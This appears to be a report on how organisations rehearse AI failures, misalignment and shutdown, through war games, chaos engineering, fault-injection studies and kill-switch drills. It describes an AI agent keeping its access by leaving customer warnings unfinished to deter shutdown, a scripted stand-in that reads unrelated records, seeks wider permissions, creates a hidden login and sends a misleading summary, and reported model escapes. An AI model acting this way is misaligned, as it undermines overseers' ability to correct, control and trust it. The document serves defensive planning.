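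*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the game itself may be responsible for this result, which looks like strong evidence that the models are dangerously aggressive. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. In the first version, the countries set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both still backed down. In the third, League and Dawson told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

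League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne gave the models goals and a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson's players could propose any move and, at first, had no set goal. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They propose testing one version of one model in one scenario while varying the goals and the type of move, which would take a few hundred runs. If the instructions turn out to cause most of the escalation, Payne's figure reflects the game's design more than the models' tendencies.

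A November 2025 game at George Mason University's National Security Institute produced almost the opposite behavior. In the game, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The scenario began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard and covered about 24 hours in five turns. The model received a list of Russian priorities, weights for the influence of different institutions, and a penalty for escalation.

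The model was good at creating problems for its opponents. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. But outside experts on Russia thought the model was too rational. It never threatened a nuclear attack or acted rashly, and at one point it proposed an environmental conference with no obvious benefit to Russia.

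Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty. Together with League and Dawson's third version, this suggests that a designer can make a language model a reckless or a careful opponent by changing its instructions. The comparison is loose, because the models and scenarios also differed. Still, if a designer tells a model to play an AI that will do anything to avoid shutdown, that behavior is to be expected and is not a forecast.

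Running the game more often wouldn't solve this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They also found that in a set of Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be following the historical record instead of responding to the situation. A model playing a rogue AI could follow science fiction plots in the same way.

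A language model may be more useful as an adviser to a human player. In an earlier test at the same institute, a model and a human team each acted as a US National Security Council during a Taiwan Strait crisis. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the model proposed some responses that the humans had missed, and the humans said they would probably have considered them. The model also sometimes failed to respond fully, which matters less if a person is choosing among its suggestions. Snow Globe already lets a human lead a team of simulated advisers, so the person playing the AI could have several.

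Wolfe also recommends giving the model a clear objective that the game's organizer can see, and having it record which alternatives it rejected and why. This would help in a debrief about a rogue AI, where players want to know what they missed. The organizer should treat the record with some suspicion, though, because League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning.

### What can someone learn by playing the AI?

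A briefing can list what an AI agent is able to do, but someone playing the agent has to work out how to use those abilities. Suppose a Halden Power employee plays the agent that corrects customers' addresses and wants to keep its access to the customer database. A briefing would mention that the agent also sends the company's texts. The player might realize that the agent doesn't need to hide if it keeps the warnings about a power cut unfinished, because the company would hesitate to shut it off before customers had been warned.

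Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that playing can change people's minds in ways that abstract discussion often doesn't. They saw players become humbler about their plans and better at understanding other actors' motives, but these are facilitators' impressions from during and just after the games. Players who leave an exercise agreeing with its designers about AI may have learned something true or may only have been persuaded by the story.

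There is good reason to doubt that the story these games produce is realistic. Players of the AI Futures Project's exercise may have read *AI 2027*, and so have a fair idea of what the AI is supposed to do. People also find it hard to play someone unlike themselves. In Intelligence Rising, even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, and it wasn't clear that confident players were more accurate. An AI with unfamiliar goals is presumably much harder to portray than a politician from the other party.

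This objection is strongest against predictions of what an AI would want. As with other misalignment scenarios, it applies much less to weaknesses the player finds in the organization, such as Halden's reliance on one account for two jobs.

A company can separate these discoveries from the fiction by limiting the player to the agent's real permissions and having an engineer rule on each move. Afterward, engineers try the successful moves on a duplicate system. If the player made 12 moves and three work on the duplicate, the company has three problems to fix and can ignore the other nine moves.

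The planner can also write the problem (AI failure, compromise or misalignment) on a sealed card for the person playing the agent. The other players then can't assume the familiar story of a rogue AI. They have to work out the problem from what the agent does, and the person playing it can change its behavior when they start asking questions.

None of the published accounts compares playing the AI with attending a briefing, but a company could test this cheaply. Half of a group would spend an hour hearing about the permissions of the company's AI agent, and the other half would spend it playing the agent. Each person would then list ways to misuse those permissions, and engineers who don't know which half wrote each list would count the ones that work.

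## Injecting faults into working AI systems

An organization can also test how it copes with a faulty AI system by introducing faults on purpose, an approach called chaos engineering. Netflix developed the method for ordinary software, where the usual worry is that part of a service will stop. An AI agent may instead keep running but make mistakes, so engineers have to adapt the method before relying on it.

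### How Netflix ran its experiments

Netflix began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen live servers. It ran only during working hours, when engineers were available to fix whatever broke. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chaos Monkey worked so well that all Netflix engineers began designing services to survive the loss of a server. Netflix then added Chaos Kong, a monthly exercise that simulated the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirected the region's traffic as if it had failed.

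*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method last updated in 2019, turns breaking things at random into an experiment by adding a measurement, a prediction and a comparison. Basiri and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving the Netflix service that records where a viewer stopped watching.

1. **Define normal operation by a measurement.** Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second. The number rises and falls predictably over the day.
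2. **Predict that it will hold.** If the bookmark service fails, viewers can start their videos from the beginning, so the number of starts should barely change.
3. **Inject the fault.** Engineers choose a small percentage of users and divide them into two groups. Every bookmark request from the first group fails, while the second group gets the normal service.
4. **Compare.** If the first group starts noticeably fewer videos, the prediction was wrong.
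5. **Repair.** The engineers fix the weakness and run the experiment again.

The second group helps separate the effect of the fault from coincidental changes. For example, if a popular series comes out during the experiment, both groups will watch more, but the difference between them will still show the effect of the fault.

Running an experiment on a small percentage of users limits the blast radius, which is how much of a system and how many users a fault or experiment can affect. Netflix's engineers could also stop an experiment early if internal measurements looked bad, even if viewers had noticed nothing.

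The faults should resemble real events, but they can be minor. Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from software mishandling a non-fatal error.

Published advice conflicts on where to run the experiments. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly prefers live traffic, because a duplicate system never behaves quite like the original. AWS's 2026 guidance, *Regularly test degraded system performance*, tells companies that run AI agents on Amazon's cloud to keep fault injection out of their live systems. For agents, AWS's advice is probably the better starting point. An agent that pays the wrong claim or deletes a record does damage that lasts after the experiment ends, whereas a Netflix viewer who loses a bookmark wastes a minute. A company can recover some of the realism by giving a duplicate agent copies of real requests.

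AWS also advises companies to write down in advance which backup should take over, how much worse the service may get and how long recovery may take. It recommends running the experiments at least monthly and blocking the release of any new version that fails them.

### Game days

Chaos Monkey mainly tests software. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which engineers deliberately cause a serious fault and the staff who would handle a real one respond to it. It is both a chaos experiment and a live drill.

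Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed the first program of this kind, GameDay, at Amazon in the early 2000s. In a 2012 discussion in Communications of the ACM, he described giving staff a few months' notice that a data center would go down, without telling them which one or when. The organizers then cut the power. In one exercise they also invented a fire, and Robbins, posing as building staff, phoned the operations team with updates.

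Google's version ran around the clock for 72 to 96 hours and involved hundreds of engineers. Some responded to the faults, while others watched to make sure the exercise didn't damage the live service. In one test, a team was out of contact for 72 hours and its colleagues had to manage without it.

In another test, the organizers took a building offline and found that it housed Google's paging system, which alerts engineers to emergencies. Thousands of alerts piled up. When the organizers ended the test, the pagers delivered them all at once, and nobody could tell the real alerts from those caused by the exercise. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this problem, because players assume that their pagers work.

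Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, said that later exercises repeated some faults that had caused serious trouble two or three years earlier, and that staff now resolved them easily. This is the organizer's own account, but it describes a repeat of the same test. Krishnan also found that teams were more reluctant to take part if people had looked for someone to blame after their earlier outages. Whoever approved an AI agent's permissions could resist a game day for the same reason.

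### Up, fast and wrong

Netflix's measurement of video starts works because a viewer who starts a video has almost certainly got the right one. The equivalent for an AI agent, such as tasks completed per hour, doesn't show whether the agent did the tasks correctly.

AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* points out that an agent's work can go wrong without a technical fault. For example, another team might change the format of the data it supplies, or an approval might arrive late. Every component still responds and monitoring shows no problems, but the results are wrong or incomplete.

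Normal operation for an AI system therefore has to include correctness. Halden Power, whose agent corrects customers' addresses, could create 100 test accounts with known correct addresses and divide them into two groups of 50. Its engineers predict that the agent will get at least 48 right in each group and change nothing except the address. For the first group, they make the address lookup return the address of the house next door. The agent finishes all 100 accounts at the usual time. It gets 49 right in the normal group but only 12 in the group with the fault. A dashboard that tracked only speed and completed tasks would not show these errors.

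Halden might fix this by having the agent compare the lookup with the customer's letter and pass any disagreement to a person. It should then rerun the experiment and count how many accounts now go to a person. If 300 of the 400 accounts a night do, the company has replaced the original problem with too much manual review.

Correctness is harder to measure than video starts. Tests on accounts with known answers are quick to check, but they may be easier than real work. Staff can review a sample of real results, though slowly. A second language model can grade the answers, but it also makes mistakes. Where possible, the best method is to check the final state of a database, for instance whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat on the right flight.

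The table lists some faults worth injecting into an AI agent. Most of them leave an ordinary dashboard looking normal.

| Fault | How engineers can cause it | What an ordinary dashboard may show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool timeout | Hold back a tool's reply for longer than the agent will wait | A slow or failed task |
| Truncated reply | Cut the model's answer off after the first third | A completed task |
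| Plausible false data | Change one digit in what a tool returns | A completed task |
| Corrupted memory | Delete or alter a note that the agent saved earlier | A completed task, perhaps with a repeated step |
| Lost message between agents | Intercept the message and discard it | A stalled task, unless the next agent carries on without it |
| Silent change of model version | Send the agent's requests to an older or weaker model | Normal or even faster service |

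The last fault is easy to turn into a game day. *Game Days for Agents*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, suggests switching the model without telling the operators and seeing whether anyone notices. Most operators will eventually face a model change, because suppliers sometimes update models and companies sometimes switch to a backup during an outage.

### Silent faults and loud ones

Several research groups have injected faults into AI agents and counted the results. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) gave an agent five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and interfered with its tools in five ways. It tested each combination of task and fault three times on each of three OpenAI models, for a total of 225 runs, or 45 per fault.

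| What the tool did | Correct answer | Wrong answer, no warning | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied slowly | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Returned obvious nonsense | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Could not be reached | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Returned slightly wrong data | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| Never replied | 15 | 2 | 28 |

Tools that never responded spoiled the most runs, but almost all of those runs ended in a timeout that an operator could see. Slightly wrong data spoiled nearly as many runs and left hardly any sign of a problem. The agents usually rejected obvious nonsense and worked out the answer themselves, but they accepted numbers that were only slightly wrong.

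The tasks were so simple that the models could do most of them without tools. In all 15 correct runs where a tool was set never to reply, the agent didn't call that tool. These runs therefore don't show agents recovering from the fault, and an agent that has to look up a customer's balance couldn't avoid the tool in this way.

*AgentCheck* (2026) shows a similar pattern in tests of five agent configurations with 12 faults. Agents passed between 8.6 and 10 tests out of 10 on average when the faults were in how a tool ran, and between 4.2 and 5.2 when they were in the quality of the data.

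AgentChaos, a tool for testing agents before release, interferes with the replies that an agent gets from its language model. Its six types of fault include server errors, empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length. The developers combined these types with two targets and four timing patterns, then added 17 special cases, for a total of 65 settings. They tried the settings on five agent systems, using four models and seven sets of test problems.

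MapCoder, in which several agents work in sequence to write a program, was the worst affected. Its success rate fell by almost 49 percentage points, averaged over the faults, on one set of short programming problems and by 49.3 on a slightly harder version. The other multi-agent systems lost 18 to 24 points on the first set.

Truncated replies did more damage than server errors or timeouts. An agent that gets an error message can try again, but a truncated reply looks complete, so the next agent builds on it. Truncation is also hard to diagnose. The developers' automatic methods correctly identified the cause of faults only about half the time overall, and in just 4.3% of truncation cases. People tended to blame the model's ability, a mistake that could lead a company to buy a more expensive model without fixing the fault.

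*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers material for practicing this kind of diagnosis. It contains 275 recorded runs from five agent systems, with ten types of injected fault and some fault-free runs for comparison. The recordings don't include labels identifying the faults. The collection is for testing diagnostic methods, but a company could make a similar one from its own agent and give its engineers 20 minutes per recording to find the problem.

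Faults that produce visible errors can also do serious damage if they persist. To build a realistic mix of faults for *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) searched 57,240 discussions from open-source projects that connect agents to tools. About 71% of the faults in the mix were explicit error messages, and 91% were permanent. They then ran 25 tasks repeatedly with two models and three kinds of agent software, for 1,350 runs with and without faults.

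A language model graded the results, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with the faults. But between 88% and 97% of the runs still finished, depending on the model and software, so a manager who tracked only completed tasks would have seen just a small dip.

The 60% figure describes a stress test, and its mix of faults exaggerates permanent ones because people report bugs that persist more often than bugs that vanish, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge. The grading also had a weakness. In one run, an agent did unit conversions from memory instead of using its tools and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The answers may well have been right, but an operator would not want an agent to give account balances from memory.

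### What makes an agent recover

Faults did much less harm in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), which covered 1,280 runs in which agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and processed orders. Agents still succeeded 96% of the time when a mixture of faults affected roughly one tool call in six. Both the tasks and the faults differed from those of Iannillo and colleagues, and many of Gupta's faults were temporary, so the agent could try again.

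Gupta compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with a self-reflecting one, which also reviews its failures before trying again. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and the self-reflecting agent from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The self-reflecting agent also needed 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for the simple agent.

The evidence for Gupta's conclusion that simpler agents cope better is weak. If both agents were equally good at recovering, chance would still produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. Gupta's fault counts also appear to include only explicit errors, so the recovery rates provide little evidence about silent faults. The study used older models, invented tasks and only two attempts per setting.

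Other experiments suggest that how agents are connected matters more than which model they use. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times while dropping, delaying, shortening or altering the messages between them. In two of the three arrangements, evidence reached the final decision-maker by a single route, and about 3% of the runs with faults succeeded. In the third, the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the decision-maker, and 53% succeeded.

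This is a large difference, but the third arrangement was almost certain to do better because its second route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. A fault that affected both routes would remove the advantage. Some runs with the right final answer also counted as failures because the evidence had not arrived intact. The result is still useful to a company deciding where to add a backup route. When Zhou and colleagues kept the faults the same and changed only the model, they rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs, compared with 19% to 27% when they changed the arrangement.

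Zhou and colleagues also measured how often failed runs showed no immediate sign of trouble. This was the case for 76% of failures caused by partial messages, which let the work continue, and for none of those caused by a lost handover of evidence, which stops it.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 faults in teams of AI agents, including memory loss and "blind trust," in which one agent was told to accept everything another sent it. Teams that could send work back for correction withstood more than 40% of the faults that caused teams working in a one-way sequence to fail. Better models were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed instructions more strictly.

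The figures in AgentChaos don't support its claim that the ranking of agent systems by robustness was identical for all four models. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but on the short programming problems, EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. The safer conclusion is that a very fragile design stays fragile whichever model it uses.

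Model size made no detectable difference to fault tolerance in the study by Iannillo and colleagues, but they compared only two models from one family and couldn't rule out a modest effect. In Iannillo's earlier experiment, the strongest model got 79% of the runs right and the weakest 55%, largely because the strongest needed its tools less. Newer models may well notice more faults than any of these did. A company should repeat the experiments when it changes models instead of relying on published figures.

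*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a broader framework for identifying how teams of agents fail, injecting those failures in an isolated environment, and eventually certifying systems that withstand them. Owotogbe planned to try it with the consulting firm Deloitte. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028, and it reports no experiments on agents. The tianpan.co post appears to cite it as confirming which failures are the most dangerous, but the paper doesn't establish this.

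These studies test agents, not the people who run them. Nobody was on call during the 29,000 runs, so the results can't show whether an operator would have noticed the incomplete messages or known what to do about them. A company needs a game day to test that, though a game day provides only a very small sample.

### How many runs does it take?

An AI agent may respond differently each time it receives the same fault. Suppose that a fault leads to harm in 10% of runs. The chance that a single run goes well is 0.9, and if the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row all go well is 0.9ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, engineers need

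1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

If a harm occurs in 10% of runs, a team needs 29 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4. For rarer harms, dividing three by the harm rate approximates the number of runs needed, so a harm that occurs in 1% of runs requires about 300.

If an injected fault causes an agent to do harm 10% of the time, a game day that injects it once has a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong, which would falsely reassure the staff. Five injections would reveal the harm only 41% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it would take 29. AWS recommends a game day every quarter, so at one injection each, 29 injections would take more than seven years.

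Companies can test how the agent behaves under a fault separately from how staff respond. Engineers first run the fault automatically, hundreds of times if necessary, on a duplicate system with no staff involved, to learn how often the agent does harm and what kind. They then pick one of the harmful runs and reproduce its results on the game day, for example by loading the same wrong addresses into a duplicate database. This makes certain that staff face the problem, so the company can see whether they notice it and what they do next.

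Combinations of faults also belong in the automatic runs. *MA-Mesh* (2026) includes a condition in which agents can crash, receive altered prompts and exchange corrupted messages during the same run. The tianpan.co post advises against combining faults on a game day, because nobody can tell afterward which fault caused which mistake.

A fault that causes no harm in 29 runs could still have a harm rate of nearly 10%. If it affected all 400 accounts that Halden's agent handles in a night, that could mean almost 40 damaged records.

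Showing that a repair has worked takes even more runs. Suppose Halden thinks a repair has cut the harm rate from 10% to 5%. It would need about 430 runs before the repair and as many after it to have an 80% chance of confirming the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. That many runs is practical for software running overnight but not for an exercise with people. It is often easier to rule the harm out, for example by removing the agent's permission to edit the field, and then check that the permission is gone.

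The calculation applies only if the test runs resemble real work. If all 29 runs use the same easy account, they show only how the agent handles that account.

### Failure, compromise and misalignment

Chaos engineering is well suited to rehearsing AI failures. Tools time out and return stale data in real use, so engineers can reproduce the cause of a failure instead of only describing its effects. They can also record real faults and add them to the tests, as AWS recommends.

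Fault injection only partly covers AI compromise. Engineers can plant a false document or a hidden instruction and see how far it spreads. The tianpan.co post suggests then asking which of the last 4,000 answers the planted document influenced. Many teams could delete the document but couldn't answer that question, because their logs don't record which documents the agent used for each answer.

Random faults don't imitate an attacker well, because an attacker looks for one input that works and then uses it repeatedly. An experiment with random emails would probably miss a trigger phrase like the one in CISA's Spam-A-Less scenario. Iannillo and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers from their mix of faults. To rehearse a compromise, a company also needs people who try to break in.

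Misalignment is the hardest to inject, because engineers can't give a working model an unwanted goal for an afternoon and then take it away. They can use a stand-in, which is a simple program that does what a misaligned agent might do. At Halden, the program could log in with a duplicate of the agent's credentials to a copy of the customer database and follow a script:

- At 02:10, it reads 50 customer records unrelated to its task.
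- At 02:30, it asks for permission to edit more fields.
- At 02:50, it creates a second login for itself.
- At 06:00, it sends a summary that mentions none of this.

With the stand-in, Halden can record which of the four actions set off an alarm, who received it, and how long that person took to suspect the agent rather than a colleague or an intruder. It can also check whether staff find the second login after they disable the first. If a manager approves the request for wider permissions without reading it, Halden learns about that weakness without needing a misaligned AI. Testing whether staff can switch off the whole system and keep working requires a larger exercise.

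Because the stand-in only follows a list of instructions, it can't show whether Halden's real model would ever do these things, how often, or in what circumstances. Finding that out requires testing the model itself.

Missing a stand-in is therefore more informative than catching it. Staff who miss a clumsy script that creates a new login in the middle of the night would probably also miss a capable agent that took more care. Catching the script within five minutes shows only that they can catch that script, because a real agent might spread the same actions over several weeks or hide them among legitimate tasks. Halden can make the script slower and less conspicuous each time until the staff miss it, which gives a rough idea of what its monitoring can detect.

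A script also can't adapt to the staff's response. If they remove its permissions, it stops, whereas a real agent might look for another way in. To simulate this, engineers can write a few alternative steps in advance or have a person take over, as in a war game.

Google labeled its exercise alerts so that staff wouldn't put them ahead of a real emergency, but a label would ruin a test of whether anyone notices the stand-in. Halden could announce that an exercise will happen sometime that month and tell only one manager on each shift the date. Anyone who wants to call the police, a regulator or a customer would have to check with that manager first. The manager also needs a way to stop the program immediately, in case a real incident starts the same night.

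## Rehearsing shutdown and work without the AI

Small injected faults can show whether staff notice a misbehaving agent. Once they notice, the company may have to switch the agent off completely and do its work by hand, and few companies seem to practice this. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. But only 12% said their organization had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, so most of the 32% can't have based their answer on regular tests. Some of the 56% may work in a different department from the person who knows, but in an incident they would have to find that person first.

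### From the order to the restart

The hypothetical insurer whose AI agent answers customers and pays small claims could first rehearse a shutdown on a duplicate of the agent, with its own credentials and a copy of the claims database. Timing starts when the duty manager hears that the agent is paying claims it should refuse.

The exercise should first test who has the authority to order the shutdown. The duty manager may have formal authority but still wait for proof, or may control the agent but not the payment system, which belongs to finance. Organizers can make this step harder by making the duty manager unreachable and seeing whether the deputy acts.

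OpenAI has tried to stop responders from waiting for proof before they pause an AI's activity. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under its new procedure, responders to an alert must pause the flagged activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The insurer could copy this rule, but it only helps if monitoring raises an alert. Axios also reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in every one of ten trials.

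The staff then have to find every running copy of the agent. An agent can start sub-agents that its operators don't always see, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (Australia's cyber intelligence agency) and its US, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

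A team tends to fail at this step when it stops everything on its own list and declares itself finished. To test for that, the organizers can leave one unlisted copy running, such as a trial version a developer forgot about. Staff are more likely to find it by checking which accounts are still logging in to the claims database and whether the model's supplier is still billing for use.

After staff stop the copies, a scheduled job could still start a new one at midnight, and payments the agent has already approved could still be waiting in a queue. Staff therefore also have to cancel the jobs, hold the queue and revoke the agent's credentials. If several agents share a key, revoking it stops all of them, so staff may hesitate. If a system checks permissions only when a session begins, the agent may keep its access after staff revoke the key. The drill should include an attempt to make a payment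 with the old key, and another attempt the next morning.

Some companies sell tools for this step, such as Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, which is owned by the software company Salesforce. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A buyer should test this claim with a credential that hasn't been registered with the product.

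Before anyone deletes anything, the insurer needs to save the agent's prompts, logs, stored notes and list of pending jobs. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that the records of one decision may be scattered across several agents, and advises against letting agents write to the logs. Some records may also be in the supplier's account, which staff can no longer open once they have suspended it. A good check is to ask someone who missed the drill to explain one wrong payment from the saved evidence.

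Stopping the agent may also stop other systems that depend on it. At Halden Power, the agent's account also sent the warning texts. At the insurer, the fraud team's software might wait forever for a summary the agent normally writes. A drill on a duplicate of the agent can miss these dependencies because the duplicate may not have them, so the insurer eventually needs to pause the real agent for a few minutes at a quiet hour, with someone ready to restore it.

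Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The insurer's staff should therefore list the agent's recent actions and decide who will correct the wrong ones.

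Restarting is probably the easiest step to rush. Before the agent goes back to work, the insurer could require four things:

- The team has found the cause, or has removed the permission that allowed the harm.
- Every credential is new.
- The agent decides a set of old claims correctly, including some like the ones it got wrong.
- Staff have entered every claim that they paid by hand, so that the agent doesn't pay it again.

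Even then, the insurer doesn't have to restore all the agent's powers at once. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in stages. The insurer might have a person approve every payment on the first day, then let the agent pay claims under $50 without approval. The person who signs off on each stage should not be the one running the department with thousands of customers waiting.

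### How a backlog delays the order

In an illustrative case, the insurer receives 4,000 requests a day and has 30 staff to answer them during a shutdown. Each can handle 40 a day, so together they answer 1,200 and leave 2,800. After three days, 8,400 requests are unanswered.

After the restart, the insurer can handle 6,200 requests a day, but 4,000 new ones still arrive. That leaves room for 2,200 old requests a day, so clearing the backlog of 8,400 would take about 3.8 days. Customers would notice the disruption for almost a week.

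The result depends heavily on what the 30 staff do after the restart. Suppose the backlog of 6,200 requests consists of 5,000 for the agent and 1,200 for the staff. If the staff return to their usual jobs as soon as the agent is back, the insurer can clear only 1,000 old requests a day, and the backlog lasts 8.4 days. Their managers should agree to the longer absence before the drill, because they will probably want the staff back on the first morning.

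A duty manager who knows these figures has a strong reason to delay shutting down the agent. The shutdown is certain to create a backlog of a known size, and everyone will know who caused it. The harm from leaving the agent running is uncertain at first, and some of it may never be discovered. So the manager puts off the decision by asking for another report, then another test.

But waiting creates a backlog too. If the agent is faulty, each extra day adds 4,000 decisions that someone may have to check, compared with 2,800 unanswered requests from a day's shutdown. Checking a decision may be quicker than making one, and a good log could narrow down which decisions need checking. The dashboard shows only one of these backlogs, but the manager should compare both.

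The manager may also be picturing a three-day shutdown when the decision is about a one-hour pause. If requests arrive evenly around the clock and nobody handles any by hand, a one-hour pause creates a backlog of 167 requests, which the restored service can clear in less than two hours. A company can therefore set a lower threshold for starting a short pause than for extending it. The drill should make players decide on the extension separately, with the number of waiting customers displayed on the wall.

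The 30 staff can also choose which requests to answer. If 400 of the daily 4,000 are urgent, such as claims from people whose homes are uninhabitable, the staff can handle all of them and still have time for 800 others. This works only if someone can identify the urgent requests without the agent, which may normally sort them.

### Keeping the ability to work by hand

The figure of 40 requests per person holds only if people can still do the job. Hospitals face the same problem when they lose their electronic records. They rehearse the loss in drills and get real practice during planned software maintenance. Staff switch to paper forms, consult a read-only copy of recent records, and later type their notes into the system. The insurer likewise needs a recent list of open claims stored where the agent can't change it, forms that match the current rules, and time to enter the results before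 the restart.

Pilots who let the autopilot do most of the flying get less practice at flying by hand. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Pilots rehearse dangerous situations in simulators. A company could similarly have staff handle some easy cases without the AI every week and keep the difficult ones for a drill.

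The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

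Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterward, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop.

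Other changes might explain the fall in the detection rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they only changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, although these were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

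A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

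The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to the first day of a shutdown, when people who relied on the AI the day before have to work without it. But the studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths, so this explanation is a guess.

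Evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter about that study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that giving part of a job to a reliable tool isn't harmful in itself. They want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice" and to measure performance with and without AI separately. The Polish team replied that its work was meant to generate hypotheses, and compared the effect to the decline in pilots' manual skills.

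A drill can directly measure how much slower an insurer's staff would become, which none of the above shows. If each person manages 30 requests a day instead of 40, the three-day shutdown leaves 9,300 unanswered instead of 8,400. Recovery then takes 4.9 days instead of 3.8, because the staff also clear old requests more slowly. The organizers should also check the quality of the answers, since tired people can keep up their speed by reading less carefully.

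### Could a government switch AI off?

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a plan for shutting down the riskiest machines. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposing a legal power that could form part of such a plan. A kill switch is a way to stop an AI system quickly. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering such a system to others.

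These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from producing output, and shut it down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order these steps after certain incidents, including an AI system interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

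In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that the need is immediate, pointing to advanced models that have already hacked other companies without authorization. Despite its name, the bill would require DHS to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving work to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators.

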